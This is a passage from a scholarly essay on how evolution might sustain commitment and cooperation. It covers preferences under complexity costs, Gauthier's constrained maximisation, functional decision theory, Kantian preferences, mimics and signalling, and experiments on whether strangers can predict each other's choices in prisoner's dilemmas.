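In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton modelled competition between agents who always take the same action and agents who act on their preferences. They assumed, as the usual models do, that all agents could see what kind of agent they were facing. Their main example is the joint hunt described earlier, where selection favoured hunters who gave a partner's payoff a quarter of the weight they gave their own. Such hunters each put in an effort of 0.667 and earn 0.4.

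A hunter who always puts in 0.667, whatever her partner is like, also earns 0.4, so selection does not remove her, and her type may become common by chance. Altruists work slightly less when they meet a selfish hunter, who then earns 0.399. Fixed hunters do not adjust, so a selfish hunter earns 0.401 with them. Once fixed hunters make up about half the population, selfish hunters can spread. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that altruism is still stable in a weak sense, since no newcomer does better while rare. But always putting in 0.625, the effort that selfish hunters choose, is stable in the same sense, so selection no longer singles out altruism when fixed acts are allowed.

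They then supposed that working out a best reply lowers a player's payoff compared with repeating a fixed act. However small the reduction, the only stable outcome in a single game is for everyone to repeat the selfish equilibrium act. If calculating lowers a hunter's payoff by 0.001, altruists earn 0.399 and lose to hunters who always put in 0.667. Those hunters then lose to others who always put in slightly less, until everyone puts in 0.625 and earns 0.391. In this case the burden of reasoning eliminates the altered motive, which is the opposite of what the view in this section requires.

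Losses of this kind also weaken the argument that stable outcomes must be efficient when people can see each other's preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, newcomers who cooperate only with each other have an advantage of 0.02 when they make up 1% of the population. If recognising each other and switching behaviour lowered their payoff by 0.05, they would die out. DiGiovanni and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain how wasteful behaviour can survive.

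But people play many games, and a separate habit for each would be hard to learn and store. Rayo and Robson speculate that an animal that can work out what to do is more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions. DiGiovanni and colleagues built this idea into simulations with two games. Each player's effort helped the other player in the first game and harmed her in the second. To do well in both, a player with fixed acts needed a separate number for each game, while a player with preferences used a single number, the weight she put on the other player's payoff. Each number lowered fitness by a set amount.

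The simulations used populations of ten players and ran for 30 rounds. In each round, players usually switched to the best reply to someone drawn from the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. Without a penalty on numbers, most populations ended up near the selfish equilibrium. With a large enough penalty, they settled on a preference that took the other player's payoff into account. When the two games were equally common, this preference was usually altruism, and everyone benefited. When 90% of games were harmful, the preference that evolved left players with nearly the worst outcome in any of the simulations. Populations settled on a single fixed act when the games were almost identical or one was extremely rare.

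The result depends on the size of the penalty. In most of their simulations, DiGiovanni and colleagues set it at about the smallest value that reliably produced preferences, which was 100 to 200 times the penalty for calculating. They admit that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an animal develops the ability to calculate once, whereas it must learn each habit separately and recognise when to use it. This is plausible, but they had no measurements of either penalty.

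Even if the penalty is realistic, it favours general rules over game-specific ones, and a preference is only one kind of general rule. Constrained maximisation and updateless policies also apply the same principle in every game, so they would not need a separate number for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues did not test them against preferences. If such a rule took fewer resources to run than guilt or anger, and others could recognise it equally well, the same penalty could favour it.

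## The view that a different way of reasoning can bind just as well

A general rule can replace guilt only if an agent who still wants the money will follow the rule when the time comes. David Gauthier argued that a rational agent would. Parfit (2001) sets out Gauthier's argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. People who break promises whenever doing so benefits them will intend to break them. Others will often notice this and leave them out of agreements that would have benefited everyone. People therefore do better if they really are trustworthy, so it is rational to have that disposition. Gauthier concluded that it is also rational to act on it, even when keeping a particular promise is worse for the agent than breaking it.

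### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

Constrained maximisers cooperate only with others who are disposed to cooperate, so they must be able to recognise each other. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning others can guess their intentions better than chance but not perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma from Frank's model, cheating a cooperator earns 6, mutual cooperation earns each player 4, mutual defection earns each 2, and being cheated earns nothing. These payoffs show how good the guesses must be.

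Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a defector, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability *q*. On average, a constrained maximiser earns 2 + *p* − *q* and a defector earns 2 + 2*q*, so the constrained maximiser does better if *p* is more than three times *q*. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 75% of the time, they must mistake fewer than 25% of defectors for their own kind. When they make up only a tenth of the population, *p* has to be more than 11 times *q*, so the rule is hard to establish when few people follow it.

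Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's calculation but argued that it may apply only to one person entering a population of rule-followers, and not to a population of rational actors. This limitation matters less for evolution, because people do not choose the dispositions they inherit.

The rule is also hard to state precisely, because if each player will cooperate only if the other would, then both cooperating and both defecting fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Peter Danielson avoided this problem by writing computer programs that approximate constrained maximisation and cooperate with copies of themselves. He also wrote a program that cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. It does better than constrained maximisation against players who cooperate with everyone, because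 it defects against them. With Frank's payoffs, it would earn 6 from each of them instead of 4. A rule that an agent follows because it benefits her gives her no reason to avoid cheating someone who cannot retaliate, but guilt might.

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Edward McClennen (1988) defended Gauthier's conclusion without relying on Gauthier's account of fairness, pointing out that the two are logically independent. McClennen's own proposal, resolute choice, concerns a single person's plans over time. A resolute trustee plans to return 4 euros and does so without a binding device. She would still rather have 6 euros than 2, but does not treat that as a reason to abandon the plan.

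### The coconut and the bomb

Parfit accepted that a disposition can benefit the person who has it, and that acquiring it can be rational, but denied that acting on it must then be rational. In his example, a man and a woman who can read each other's intentions live on a desert island. He keeps trying to enslave her by threatening to explode a bomb, so she makes herself into someone who ignores threats. This keeps her free until he has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her disposition and refuses, they will both die.

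Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had earlier saved the woman's life. Acquiring it would then have made her life go better overall, so under Gauthier's revised view, she should still refuse the coconut.

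Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must benefit a person at the time she acts on it. That would save the woman on the island, but it would also release the trustee from her promise. Trustworthiness benefits her while the trustor is deciding whether to hand over his money. Once she has the money, being trustworthy costs her 4 euros and gains her nothing, unless she is negotiating another agreement at the same time.

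The economist Ken Binmore reached a similar conclusion from game theory. According to Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), he insists that a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should defect even if she is certain that the other will cooperate. He also doubts that people can read each other as well as Gauthier's argument requires. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore uses the name "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" for the idea that people can reliably signal how they are disposed to act, which he finds in both Gauthier and Frank. He remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit.

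Newspapers have less reason to report the promises people keep, and Gauthier's argument leaves room for some deceit. In the example above, constrained maximisers could be deceived by a fifth of the defectors they met and still do better, provided they recognised more than 60% of their own kind. The point about defecting at the last moment is harder to answer. One reply is that a person who has settled a question does not reopen it unless something unexpected happens. The trustee knew when she made her promise that she would later hold 6 euros and want to keep them, so nothing unexpected has happened to make her reconsider. She could still do so, which means that she keeps her promise voluntarily and not from the kind of compulsion MacIntosh described.

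This reply works less well for threats. If Jones resolves to sue anyone who steals his briefcase, and expects this to deter thieves, a theft will surprise him and give him good reason to reconsider just when he needs to carry out the threat. Anger avoids this problem because the theft itself provokes it.

Parfit accepts that people might benefit from believing Gauthier's theory, but denies that this would make the theory true. Selection could therefore spread a false belief that keeping promises is always rational, if the people who held it found more partners.

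### Functional decision theory among defectors

Functional decision theory gives an agent a reason, at the moment of choice, to keep her word, without requiring her to defer to an earlier plan. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent compares her options by imagining that she acts differently while everything her act does not cause stays the same, including any prediction someone has already made about her. Under functional decision theory, she treats her act as the output of a decision procedure and imagines that procedure giving a different output. If someone else's choice or prediction depends on the same procedure, she imagines that choice or prediction changing too.

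Noah Topper illustrates the difference in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Two cooperators earn 7 each and two defectors earn 4 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns 1. A causal agent treats her copy's choice as fixed and defects, so both copies earn 4. A functional agent reasons that her copy will do whatever she does, so both cooperate and earn 7. A functional agent may also cooperate with an imperfect copy. If the other player makes the same choice as her 80% of the time, she expects 5.8 from cooperating and 5.2 from defecting. She cooperates whenever the probability of a matching choice is above 75%.

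Topper then simulated 10,000 agents playing this game with random partners. At the start, a third always defected, as causal agents would, a third always cooperated, and a third used functional decision theory. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time and otherwise indicated one of the other two types with equal probability. The functional agents worked out that they should cooperate if the signal indicated another functional agent and defect otherwise. The table shows what each type earned on average in the first generation.

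| Type | Against defectors | Against cooperators | Against functional agents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Functional agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Functional agents earned slightly less than defectors did against each of the other two types, because the signal occasionally led them to cooperate by mistake. Their whole advantage came from meeting each other. They also exploited unconditional cooperators nearly as thoroughly as the defectors did.

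In each generation, Topper paired the agents 100 times, copied 1% of them, favoring high earners, removed 1%, favoring low earners, and mutated 0.1% to a random type. Functional agents came to dominate. They also did well in six further runs with randomly chosen prisoner's dilemma payoffs. When defectors made up about 90% of the starting population, functional agents still took over, but only because of mutation. Without it, the proportions hardly changed, because functional agents defect when there are too few of their own kind to make cooperation worthwhile.

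The functional agents' advantage depends on the signal's accuracy. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and did no better than the defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over. There is a threshold because cooperating on a favourable signal is worthwhile only if two functional agents are likely enough to recognise each other. In the first generation, when the three types are equally common, that likelihood must be more than half, which requires an accuracy of about 71%. A weaker signal can be enough later, once functional agents are more common.

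Someone can manage with a much weaker signal if others have to read them but they don't have to read others. Topper tested this in a game equivalent to the one with the stranded traveller and the driver, in which an agent could gain 10,000 if a predictor expected it to give up 1,000 afterwards. When the predictor was right 99% of the time, functional agents averaged 9,910 and causal agents 1,100. With these payoffs, functional agents would do better as long as the predictor was right more than 53% of the time.

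These results show that conditional cooperation can beat unconditional defection, but not that it has to come from a different way of reasoning. The prisoner's dilemma simulation contained no agents with altered motives. Suppose we replace the functional agents with causal ones who feel guilty about cheating anyone who seems to be of their own kind, and this guilt is worse than losing 3. They would cooperate on the same signal and earn the same 6.8. The two types would behave differently only when their kind was rare or the signal was poor. Functional agents would then stop cooperating, while guilt would keep the causal agents cooperating even though they would earn more by defecting.

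The simulation contained no mimics either. A few agents who sent the functional agents' signal just as reliably but always defected would average 7.8 in the first generation (4 from defectors, 10 from cooperators and 9.4 from functional agents), more than anyone else. They would spread until functional agents stopped trusting the signal. Altered motives face the same problem of mimics, so altering an agent's reasoning instead does nothing to solve it.

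Topper also gave the functional agents the correct population shares and told them which other agents shared their procedure. He says the theory's biggest open problem is that no one has a method for detecting such connections from raw data. Human ancestors would have faced that problem with every stranger. Still, he suggests that norms such as honour may have become part of how people reason, because others can partly see their intentions.

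### What if everyone did that?

If evolution did alter human reasoning, one trace might be the habit of asking what would happen if everyone behaved in a certain way. Binmore (2015) recalls in *Why all the fuss?* that his mother liked to ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He was not persuaded. One person's choice does not make others choose the same, and Amadae reports that Binmore, as an economist, calls Kant's version of this argument magical thinking.

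Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, showed how selection could favour such thinking all the same. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the fitness of someone who does *x* when her partner does *y*. Their partly Kantian agent chooses *x* to maximise

(1 − *κ*) · *w*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* · *w*(*x*, *x*).

The first term is her actual fitness. The second is the fitness she would have if her partner acted as she does, which she weights by *κ*, a number between 0 and 1. If *κ* is 0, she is selfish, and if it is 1, she considers only what would happen if both acted alike.

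Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, which is worth 1, or go after a stag, which is worth 3 to each if both go and nothing to a hunter who goes alone. If her partner is hunting hare, a selfish hunter does the same. So does an altruist, since going after the stag alone would not help her partner. A hunter with a *κ* of 1/2 values the hare at 1 and the stag at 1.5, which is half of the 0 she will get plus half of the 3 she would get if her partner went too, so she goes after the stag. As long as no one else shares her preference, she goes hungry. But if her relatives share it and she often hunts with them, the preference benefits her.

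The weight that selection favours equals the probability that a rare type meets its own kind, minus the probability that other people meet that type. If this difference is 1/2, a rare newcomer who does *x* meets her own kind half the time, so her average fitness is half of *w*(*x*, *y*) plus half of *w*(*x*, *x*). The residents already maximise this average, so no newcomer can do better. When people meet at random, the difference is 0 and selection favours selfishness.

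Nobody in this model can see anyone else's preferences, so it explains cooperation without commitment. How much cooperation it explains depends on the payoffs. In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, a partly Kantian player cooperates only if her *κ* is above 1/2, which is a lot to expect among strangers. A smaller *κ* would be enough if she gave up less by cooperating. Alger and Weibull add that partly Kantian players may also reject positive offers in the ultimatum game.

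The Kantian agent seems to reason differently, but in the model she has a preference that she satisfies in the ordinary way. A functional agent who cared only about her own fitness would arrive at the same formula if she thought her partner would decide as she did with probability *κ* and otherwise do *y*. Both agents consider what would happen if others acted alike, the Kantian agent because of what she wants and the functional agent because of what she believes about her partner. The functional agent's reasoning is not magical thinking, provided she is right about how often her partner will decide as she does.

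### Rules for choosing in any game

Selection might also act on the principles people apply across many games. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) let eight such principles compete in thousands of randomly generated games with two players and two acts. Some players cared about their own payoff, some about the sum of both players' payoffs, some about the difference between the two, and some about regret, which is how much more they could have earned given what the other player did. Players following four of the principles assumed that the other player was equally likely to do either act, while players following the other four assumed nothing about him and guarded against the worst case.

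Suppose that in the example of the two hunters, a lone stag hunter still catches something worth 0.5. A cautious player who cares about payoffs compares the worst outcomes, 0.5 for stag and 1 for hare, and hunts hare. A cautious player who cares about regret compares how far each choice could leave her below the best she could have done, which is at most 0.5 for stag and 2 for hare, so she hunts stag. Two players like her earn 3 each instead of 1.

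When every player was cautious, regret was the only stable concern. In the full contest with occasional mutation, players who cared about regret made up about two thirds of the population, and players who maximised their expected payoff made up 28%. Payoff maximisation is therefore not guaranteed to win when players lack definite beliefs. The contest shows that selection can favour one general way of choosing over another. But it did not test whether selection would favour a way of choosing that binds, because none of the eight principles involves keeping a promise or carrying out a threat, and players could not see which principle others used.

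In team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach developed in a book published in 2006, a player asks what she and the other player should do together, and then does her part, rather than asking what she should do given what the other will do. Amadae illustrates this with two prisoners who will each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. A prisoner who sees herself as part of a team stays silent because that is best for the team, although she would do better by confessing.

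Team reasoning explains some commitments better than others. It would lead the trustor to hand over his 3 euros, because the pair then has 6. It gives the trustee no reason to return 4 of them, unless the team also cares how its members divide the money. It also gives the responder in the ultimatum game no reason to refuse a low offer, since refusing costs the team all 4 euros. And a team reasoner needs some way to tell whether the other person regards her as a teammate, since some people may not.

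Agents can also bind themselves by not finding out how much they would gain by letting a partner down. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this in *Cooperate without Looking* (2015). In their model, one player can check this gain before she decides whether to cooperate, and her partner can see whether she checks.

Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 1 to each of them, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so the relationship is worth 10 to her. Betraying him would usually gain her 2, but one time in ten it would gain her 30. If she checks the gain before deciding, she will betray him when it is 30. If he loses 20 each time he is betrayed, he loses 1.1 per round on average with a partner who checks, so he leaves as soon as he sees her check. If she never checks, he stays. She has no reason to start, because checking once and then betraying him would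 gain her only 4.8 on average, less than the 10 she would get from the relationship.

This would explain why people value a friend who agrees to help before hearing how much trouble it will be. The player has ordinary motives and makes no mistakes. But the arrangement relies on the relationship continuing, so it does not solve a commitment problem in a one-shot game. It also suggests that people can see how someone decides as well as what she decides, since a friend can notice when she hesitates or asks how much trouble the favor will be.

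### One act under two descriptions

Like the Kantian and functional agents, altruists and animals that follow an inherited rule can act alike for different reasons. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out an exact match between economists' models of altruism and biologists' models of how animals respond to each other. In the joint hunt described earlier, the altruistic hunters that selection favoured do best, by their own preferences, if they put in 0.5 plus a quarter of their partner's effort. Biologists have studied animals that inherit a response rule of this form, without caring about anyone. Two hunters who follow the rule put in exactly as much effort as two altruists do, so someone watching them hunt could not tell which kind they were.

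Any rule can be redescribed as a preference in this way, because any consistent behaviour fits some set of preferences. Binmore thinks such a description is useful only if it predicts what people will do in new situations. By that standard, guilt differs from a policy of keeping promises, even though both lead the trustee to return 4 euros. If the trustor had 300 euros instead of 3, the trustee would receive 600 and have to return 400. Guilt that feels as bad as losing 5 euros would not stop her from keeping all 600, but an updateless policy would still have her return the 400, since being trusted leaves her with 200. Frank's remark that someone who would return $1,000 might keep $50,000 fits a motive of limited strength better than a policy, although people may also follow a policy imperfectly.

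When a motive and a rule lead to the same acts, the trustor has no reason to prefer one to the other, unless one is easier for him to recognise or harder for the trustee to abandon once she has his money. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in the prisoner's dilemma, agents whose intentions are visible may do better if they can commit irrevocably to a course of action than if they always follow the intentions they have when they act.

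The trustee cannot argue herself out of guilt, though enough money will outweigh it. A policy of paying applies however much money is at stake, but she may persuade herself that the present case is an exception. Someone who sincerely accepts functional decision theory is less likely to do this, because she thinks paying is the best choice even when she already has the money. However, the trustor still has to find out that she accepts the theory, and accepting it does not produce a visible sign such as a blush.

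## Whether dispositions can be read and faked

Mimics, who show the signs of trustworthiness without being trustworthy, threaten a trustee who keeps her word on principle as much as one who keeps it from guilt. Samuelson concluded in *Recent Developments in Evolution* that selection will tend to produce such mimics, so theorists need models in which the signs of a preference evolve along with the preference.

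### Signals and mimics

In 1990 Arthur Robson showed how cooperation can start among defectors through a "secret handshake", as Heller and Mohlin (2019) recount in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. The newcomers described earlier, who spread among defectors in Frank's prisoner's dilemma, could see each other's preferences. Robson's newcomers need only a gesture that the defectors don't already use. They cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else, so they also spread until everybody makes the gesture and earns 4.

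Now a mimic appears who makes the gesture and then defects. She earns 6 from an honest partner, who earns nothing. When mimics are 1% of the population, they average 5.96 and the honest people average 3.96. Mimics take over, the gesture no longer identifies cooperators, and everyone earns 2 again. This lasts only until someone invents a new gesture, which mimics can then copy.

The cycle needs new signals, because newcomers cannot recognise each other if defectors already use every signal available. A new kind of blush is harder to invent than a new gesture, which might slow the cycle a great deal. Robson and Samuelson argued in 2011 that theorists cannot take this for granted, because the signs of emotion and their connection with real feelings are products of evolution. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, mention the less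 extreme possibility that an arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers might leave a population in which most people cooperate and a few exploit them.

### One cause for the blush and the good behaviour

Biologists call the same problem the green beard. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible feature, the ability to recognise that feature in others, and a tendency to help those who had it. Richard Dawkins later suggested a green beard as the feature. Such a gene is unlikely to exist, and if it did, it would be vulnerable to a mutant that kept the beard but stopped helping. Several critics have objected that Frank's theory depends on a gene of this kind.

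Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, accepts the objection to Frank's 1987 model. That model contains honest people who look honest and dishonest people who look dishonest, but no dishonest people who look honest. Adding this third type drives the honest people to extinction.

Koliofotis thinks Frank's book offers a better explanation, which he calls the red-beard explanation. An emotion such as sympathy causes both the visible expression and the cooperative behaviour, so a mutation that removed the behaviour would have to remove the sympathy, and the expression with it. The explanation does not specify which genes are involved, so it does not need one gene with several convenient effects. A mutant who lost all three traits would not gain, because she would lose her partners too.

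One objection is that the brain might produce the expression and the behaviour through separate mechanisms, which selection could change independently. Koliofotis replies that evolution usually builds new mechanisms out of old ones, so the two mechanisms would probably share parts.

Even so, a mutation could make the emotion slightly weaker, or leave it in place and weaken its effect on behaviour. Cheating a cooperator in Frank's game gains 2, so a person whose guilt feels as bad as losing 2.1 stays honest, while a person whose guilt feels as bad as losing 1.9 cheats every time. The two would blush almost equally. Koliofotis notes that emotional expressions vary in clarity and that honest people need only look different from cheaters on average. But then the explanation depends on how well observers can tell strong feelings from slightly weaker ones.

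If he is right about the shared cause, emotions have an advantage over a policy of keeping promises, which has no known bodily sign. People also cannot inspect each other's reasoning as they might inspect a program's code.

### Making deception too expensive

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each person in their model inherits a set of preferences and a level of cunning. Extra cunning lowers her fitness, either because brain tissue uses energy or because she could have spent the time developing it on learning something else. When two people meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. If she fails, or if they are equally cunning, each sees the other's preferences.

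Suppose everyone has the minimum of cunning, cooperates and earns 4. A more cunning newcomer earns 6 when she deceives someone and 4 when she fails, since she can then cooperate like everyone else. If her cunning lowers her fitness by 0.5 and works 20% of the time, she averages 3.9 and her type dies out. If it works 40% of the time, she averages 4.3 and her type spreads.

Cooperation is stable if the fitness a mimic loses by deceiving, divided by the chance that the deception works, is at least as large as the gain from cheating. In the example, the gain is 2 and the result is 2.5 when deception works 20% of the time and 1.25 when it works 40% of the time, so cooperation is stable only in the first case. When the gain from cheating is larger, deception must reduce fitness more to keep people honest, so a population that is safe from mimics when little is at stake might be vulnerable when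 a lot is.

Heller and Mohlin also proved that in almost every game, only efficient outcomes can be stable, however easy deception is. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is never stable, because mutants can use a secret handshake to recognize and cooperate with each other. But when deception is easy, cooperation isn't stable either, so the population never settles.

The main version of the model makes things much easier for honest people, because they can read each other perfectly unless someone makes an effort to deceive them. If people were hard to read to begin with, a mimic would not need to be cunning.

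Honest people might also prove themselves by making a sacrifice. Hopkins (2014), in *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling*, found that altruists who are good at working out what others think have a larger advantage over selfish people if they can signal their altruism. This holds even though signalling requires a sacrifice, provided that it leads to better partners. According to an earlier version, *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing and Signalling*, selfish newcomers who understand other minds equally well will not then displace the altruists.

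A signal would not keep mimics out just by lowering the sender's payoff. In Frank's game, being taken for a cooperator and paired with one raises an honest person's payoff from 2 to 4 and a cheat's from 2 to 6. If the signal lowered everyone's payoff by 3, cheats would send it and honest people would not. The signal has to lower cheats' payoffs more. If it took 1 from honest people and more than 4 from cheats, only honest people would send it. Manson and colleagues point out that selection would still favour any mutation that let cheats send the signal at no greater loss than honest people.

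One person can lose more than another by sending the same signal, even if they don't differ biologically. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) models people who help others because they have a stake in their welfare. Suppose a favour takes 2 from the helper and gives the recipient 4. A helper who eventually gets back half of the recipient's gain loses nothing, while a helper with no such stake loses 2. Helping is then a reliable sign of a stake, and recipients have reason to trust those who help. But someone with a stake in another person's welfare already has an ordinary reason to treat him well, so she has less need to commit herself to doing so.

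### Choosing whom to deal with

In the current version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026), by Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu, people choose their partners instead of meeting at random. Two people leave their current partners whenever they both prefer each other, and a pair can toss a coin to decide who does what.

Suppose two people have a job to do. Whoever does the hard part ends up with 2, and whoever does the easy part ends up with 8. If both insist on the easy part, as selfish people do, they get 3 each. People who care only about the pair's total will divide the job, but they don't mind which part they do, so others can leave them with the hard part every time.

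Wang and Wu describe two sorts of people who avoid both problems when everyone can see what others want. Morally constrained people insist on the highest total and, subject to that, want as much as possible for themselves. If one of them keeps getting the hard part, she leaves and finds someone like herself to toss a coin with, so she averages 5. Parochial people want the highest total when dealing with their own kind and get no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else. They pair up with each other, so whatever one gives up goes to another.

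When preferences are hidden, only parochial people reliably keep their advantage. A morally constrained person who is stuck with the hard part may stay with her partner, because a stranger might treat her worse. A parochial person has nothing to lose by leaving an outsider, so even a small chance of finding one of her own kind makes leaving worthwhile.

Hidden preferences don't let mimics in because the model describes the pairings people reach once nobody wants to switch. In a prisoner's dilemma, a group that contained both parochial people and mimics would not be stable, since the mimics would insist on defecting and the parochial people would keep looking for better partners. By the time the switching stops, the mimics are in a group of their own and everyone knows which group is which. Wang and Wu suggest informally that people could learn this by watching who leaves whom and what they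 do next. That takes time and people watching, so a mimic who meets a stranger only once gets her payoff of 6 before anyone finds out what she is.

### Guessing after a conversation

Frank tested his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. They put 99 students who didn't know each other into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each student then made her choices and predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance.

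Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the original and two earlier replications, by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Lawrence Reed and two colleagues (2012). They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicted cooperation from someone who cooperated, divided by the odds that she predicted it from someone who defected. An odds ratio of 1 means the predictions were no better than chance.

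| Experiment | Participants | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 198 | 30 minutes in threes | Better than chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes in pairs | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 158 | 10 minutes in pairs | Better than chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes in threes or fours | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) |
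| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes in threes | 2.2 (1.0 to 4.6) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes in pairs or threes | 4.0 (1.7 to 9.5) |
| All six combined | | | | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.6) |

People can therefore predict a stranger's choice to some extent, even when he has a reason to mislead them. These easy cases don't explain the accuracy: Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would defect, since their partners always believed them. But the six results differ more than chance would explain. In study 3, the players learned each other's decisions afterwards, which gave them an ordinary reason to protect their reputations. Without that study, the combined odds ratio is 2.0. The players in all six experiments were students, who might also have expected to meet again on campus.

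Manson and colleagues got much less favourable results. They told 105 students that the study was about small talk, put them into same-sex groups of three strangers and let them talk for ten minutes. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive $6. They then guessed what their two partners had done to them and to each other. Other students, some of whom knew about the game beforehand, watched the conversations on video and guessed too. Everyone earned $1 for each correct guess.

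| Who guessed | Guesses | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person the choice affected | 206 | 109 | 108 |
| The third person in the conversation | 206 | 112 | 117 |
| Viewers who didn't know about the game | 409 | 228 | 210 |
| Viewers who did know about it | 411 | 213 | 207 |

Only the viewers who didn't know about the game came close to beating chance reliably, and all their success came from guesses about the opposite sex, a pattern Manson and colleagues had not predicted. The people in the conversation did no better than chance. The guessers also didn't agree with each other, so they weren't making the same mistakes. Yet over 90% of the students treated both their partners alike, which suggests that they had fairly consistent dispositions for others to detect.

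An earlier experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues also used an unannounced game. Strangers who talked face to face predicted each other's behavior better than strangers who chatted online, and people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or face gave their partners less. In the study by Manson and colleagues, these movements didn't predict what people did or what others guessed they would do.

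Whether players know about the game beforehand may explain much of the difference. If they know about it while they talk, a student who plans to cheat her partner has something to feel guilty about, and her partner could detect that intention. If they don't know, her partner could detect only a general disposition. Frank's account of the blushing liar requires that people can detect intentions. If they can, a trustor can ask a trustee what she will do and watch her as she answers.

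However, correct guesses in the announced games may not show that people can read character. Among the students Manson and colleagues studied, 87% expected a partner to treat them as they had treated that partner. Two people who get on well may each cooperate because they expect the other to, and both predictions will be right even though neither person has detected a conscience in the other.

### Angry faces and smiles

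A threat of anger has to deter people before anyone is angry, so Smith needs to know while Jones is still calm whether a stolen briefcase would make Jones furious. In *Predictably angry*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) used the ultimatum game to test whether people can make this kind of prediction. They photographed responders before telling them which game they would play, and filmed them with webcams as they played. Other people then saw pairs of photographs, each pair showing one responder who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted one, and tried to pick out the rejecter.

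The observers did 10% better than random guessing, so they were right for at most 60% of the pairs. Responders who reacted angrily to a low offer were also more likely to reject it. Both findings support the commitment theory, since a photograph carries far less information than a meeting, and the responders had no reason yet to look threatening. But the observers knew that exactly one person in each pair had refused, which made their task easier than that of a proposer, who has to judge a single face.

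Smiles are harder to interpret. In the 2012 experiment by Reed and his colleagues, players discussed a prisoner's dilemma before playing it, and coders recorded their facial movements. Reed and DeScioli report that players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This held for "felt" smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, and for smiles without that movement, which psychologists regard as more contrived. If contrived smiles also predict cooperation, the difficulty of controlling the eye muscle cannot be what makes smiles informative.

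The people who saw these smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate. They may not have believed the smiles, or may have believed them and taken advantage. If a smile predicts how someone will behave but doesn't lead others to treat her better, it could make her easier to exploit. In some other experiments, though, smiles did make partners more cooperative.

### How accurate is accurate enough

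Honest people may die out even if they can tell cooperators from defectors better than chance. The standard worked out earlier for constrained maximisers applies to anyone who cooperates only with people who seem to be cooperators. In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, when such people make up half the population and the rest always defect, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they mistake a defector for a cooperator. If they recognise 70% of cooperators, they can mistake at most 23% of defectors for cooperators, which is an odds ratio of 7.7.

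At the combined odds ratio of 2.2, people who recognise 70% of cooperators also mistake 52% of defectors for cooperators. The cooperators would then average 2.18 and the defectors 3.03. Being more suspicious would not solve the cooperators' problem, because someone who trusts fewer people makes fewer mistakes but also misses more cooperators. The ratio of her recognition rate to her error rate can never exceed the odds ratio.

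The same accuracy is enough when the cooperator gives up little. If cooperating took only 0.4 instead of 2, and still gave the other player 4, cooperators would average 3.16 and defectors 3.03. With these rates of recognition and error, the benefit has to be at least about 6.6 times what the cooperator gives up for cooperators to do better. In the games that Frank's team, Brosig, Reed's team and Manson's team used, it was exactly twice. People's ability to read each other could therefore help to explain why they do valuable favours that require little of them, but on these figures it could not have sustained the cooperation that the students showed.

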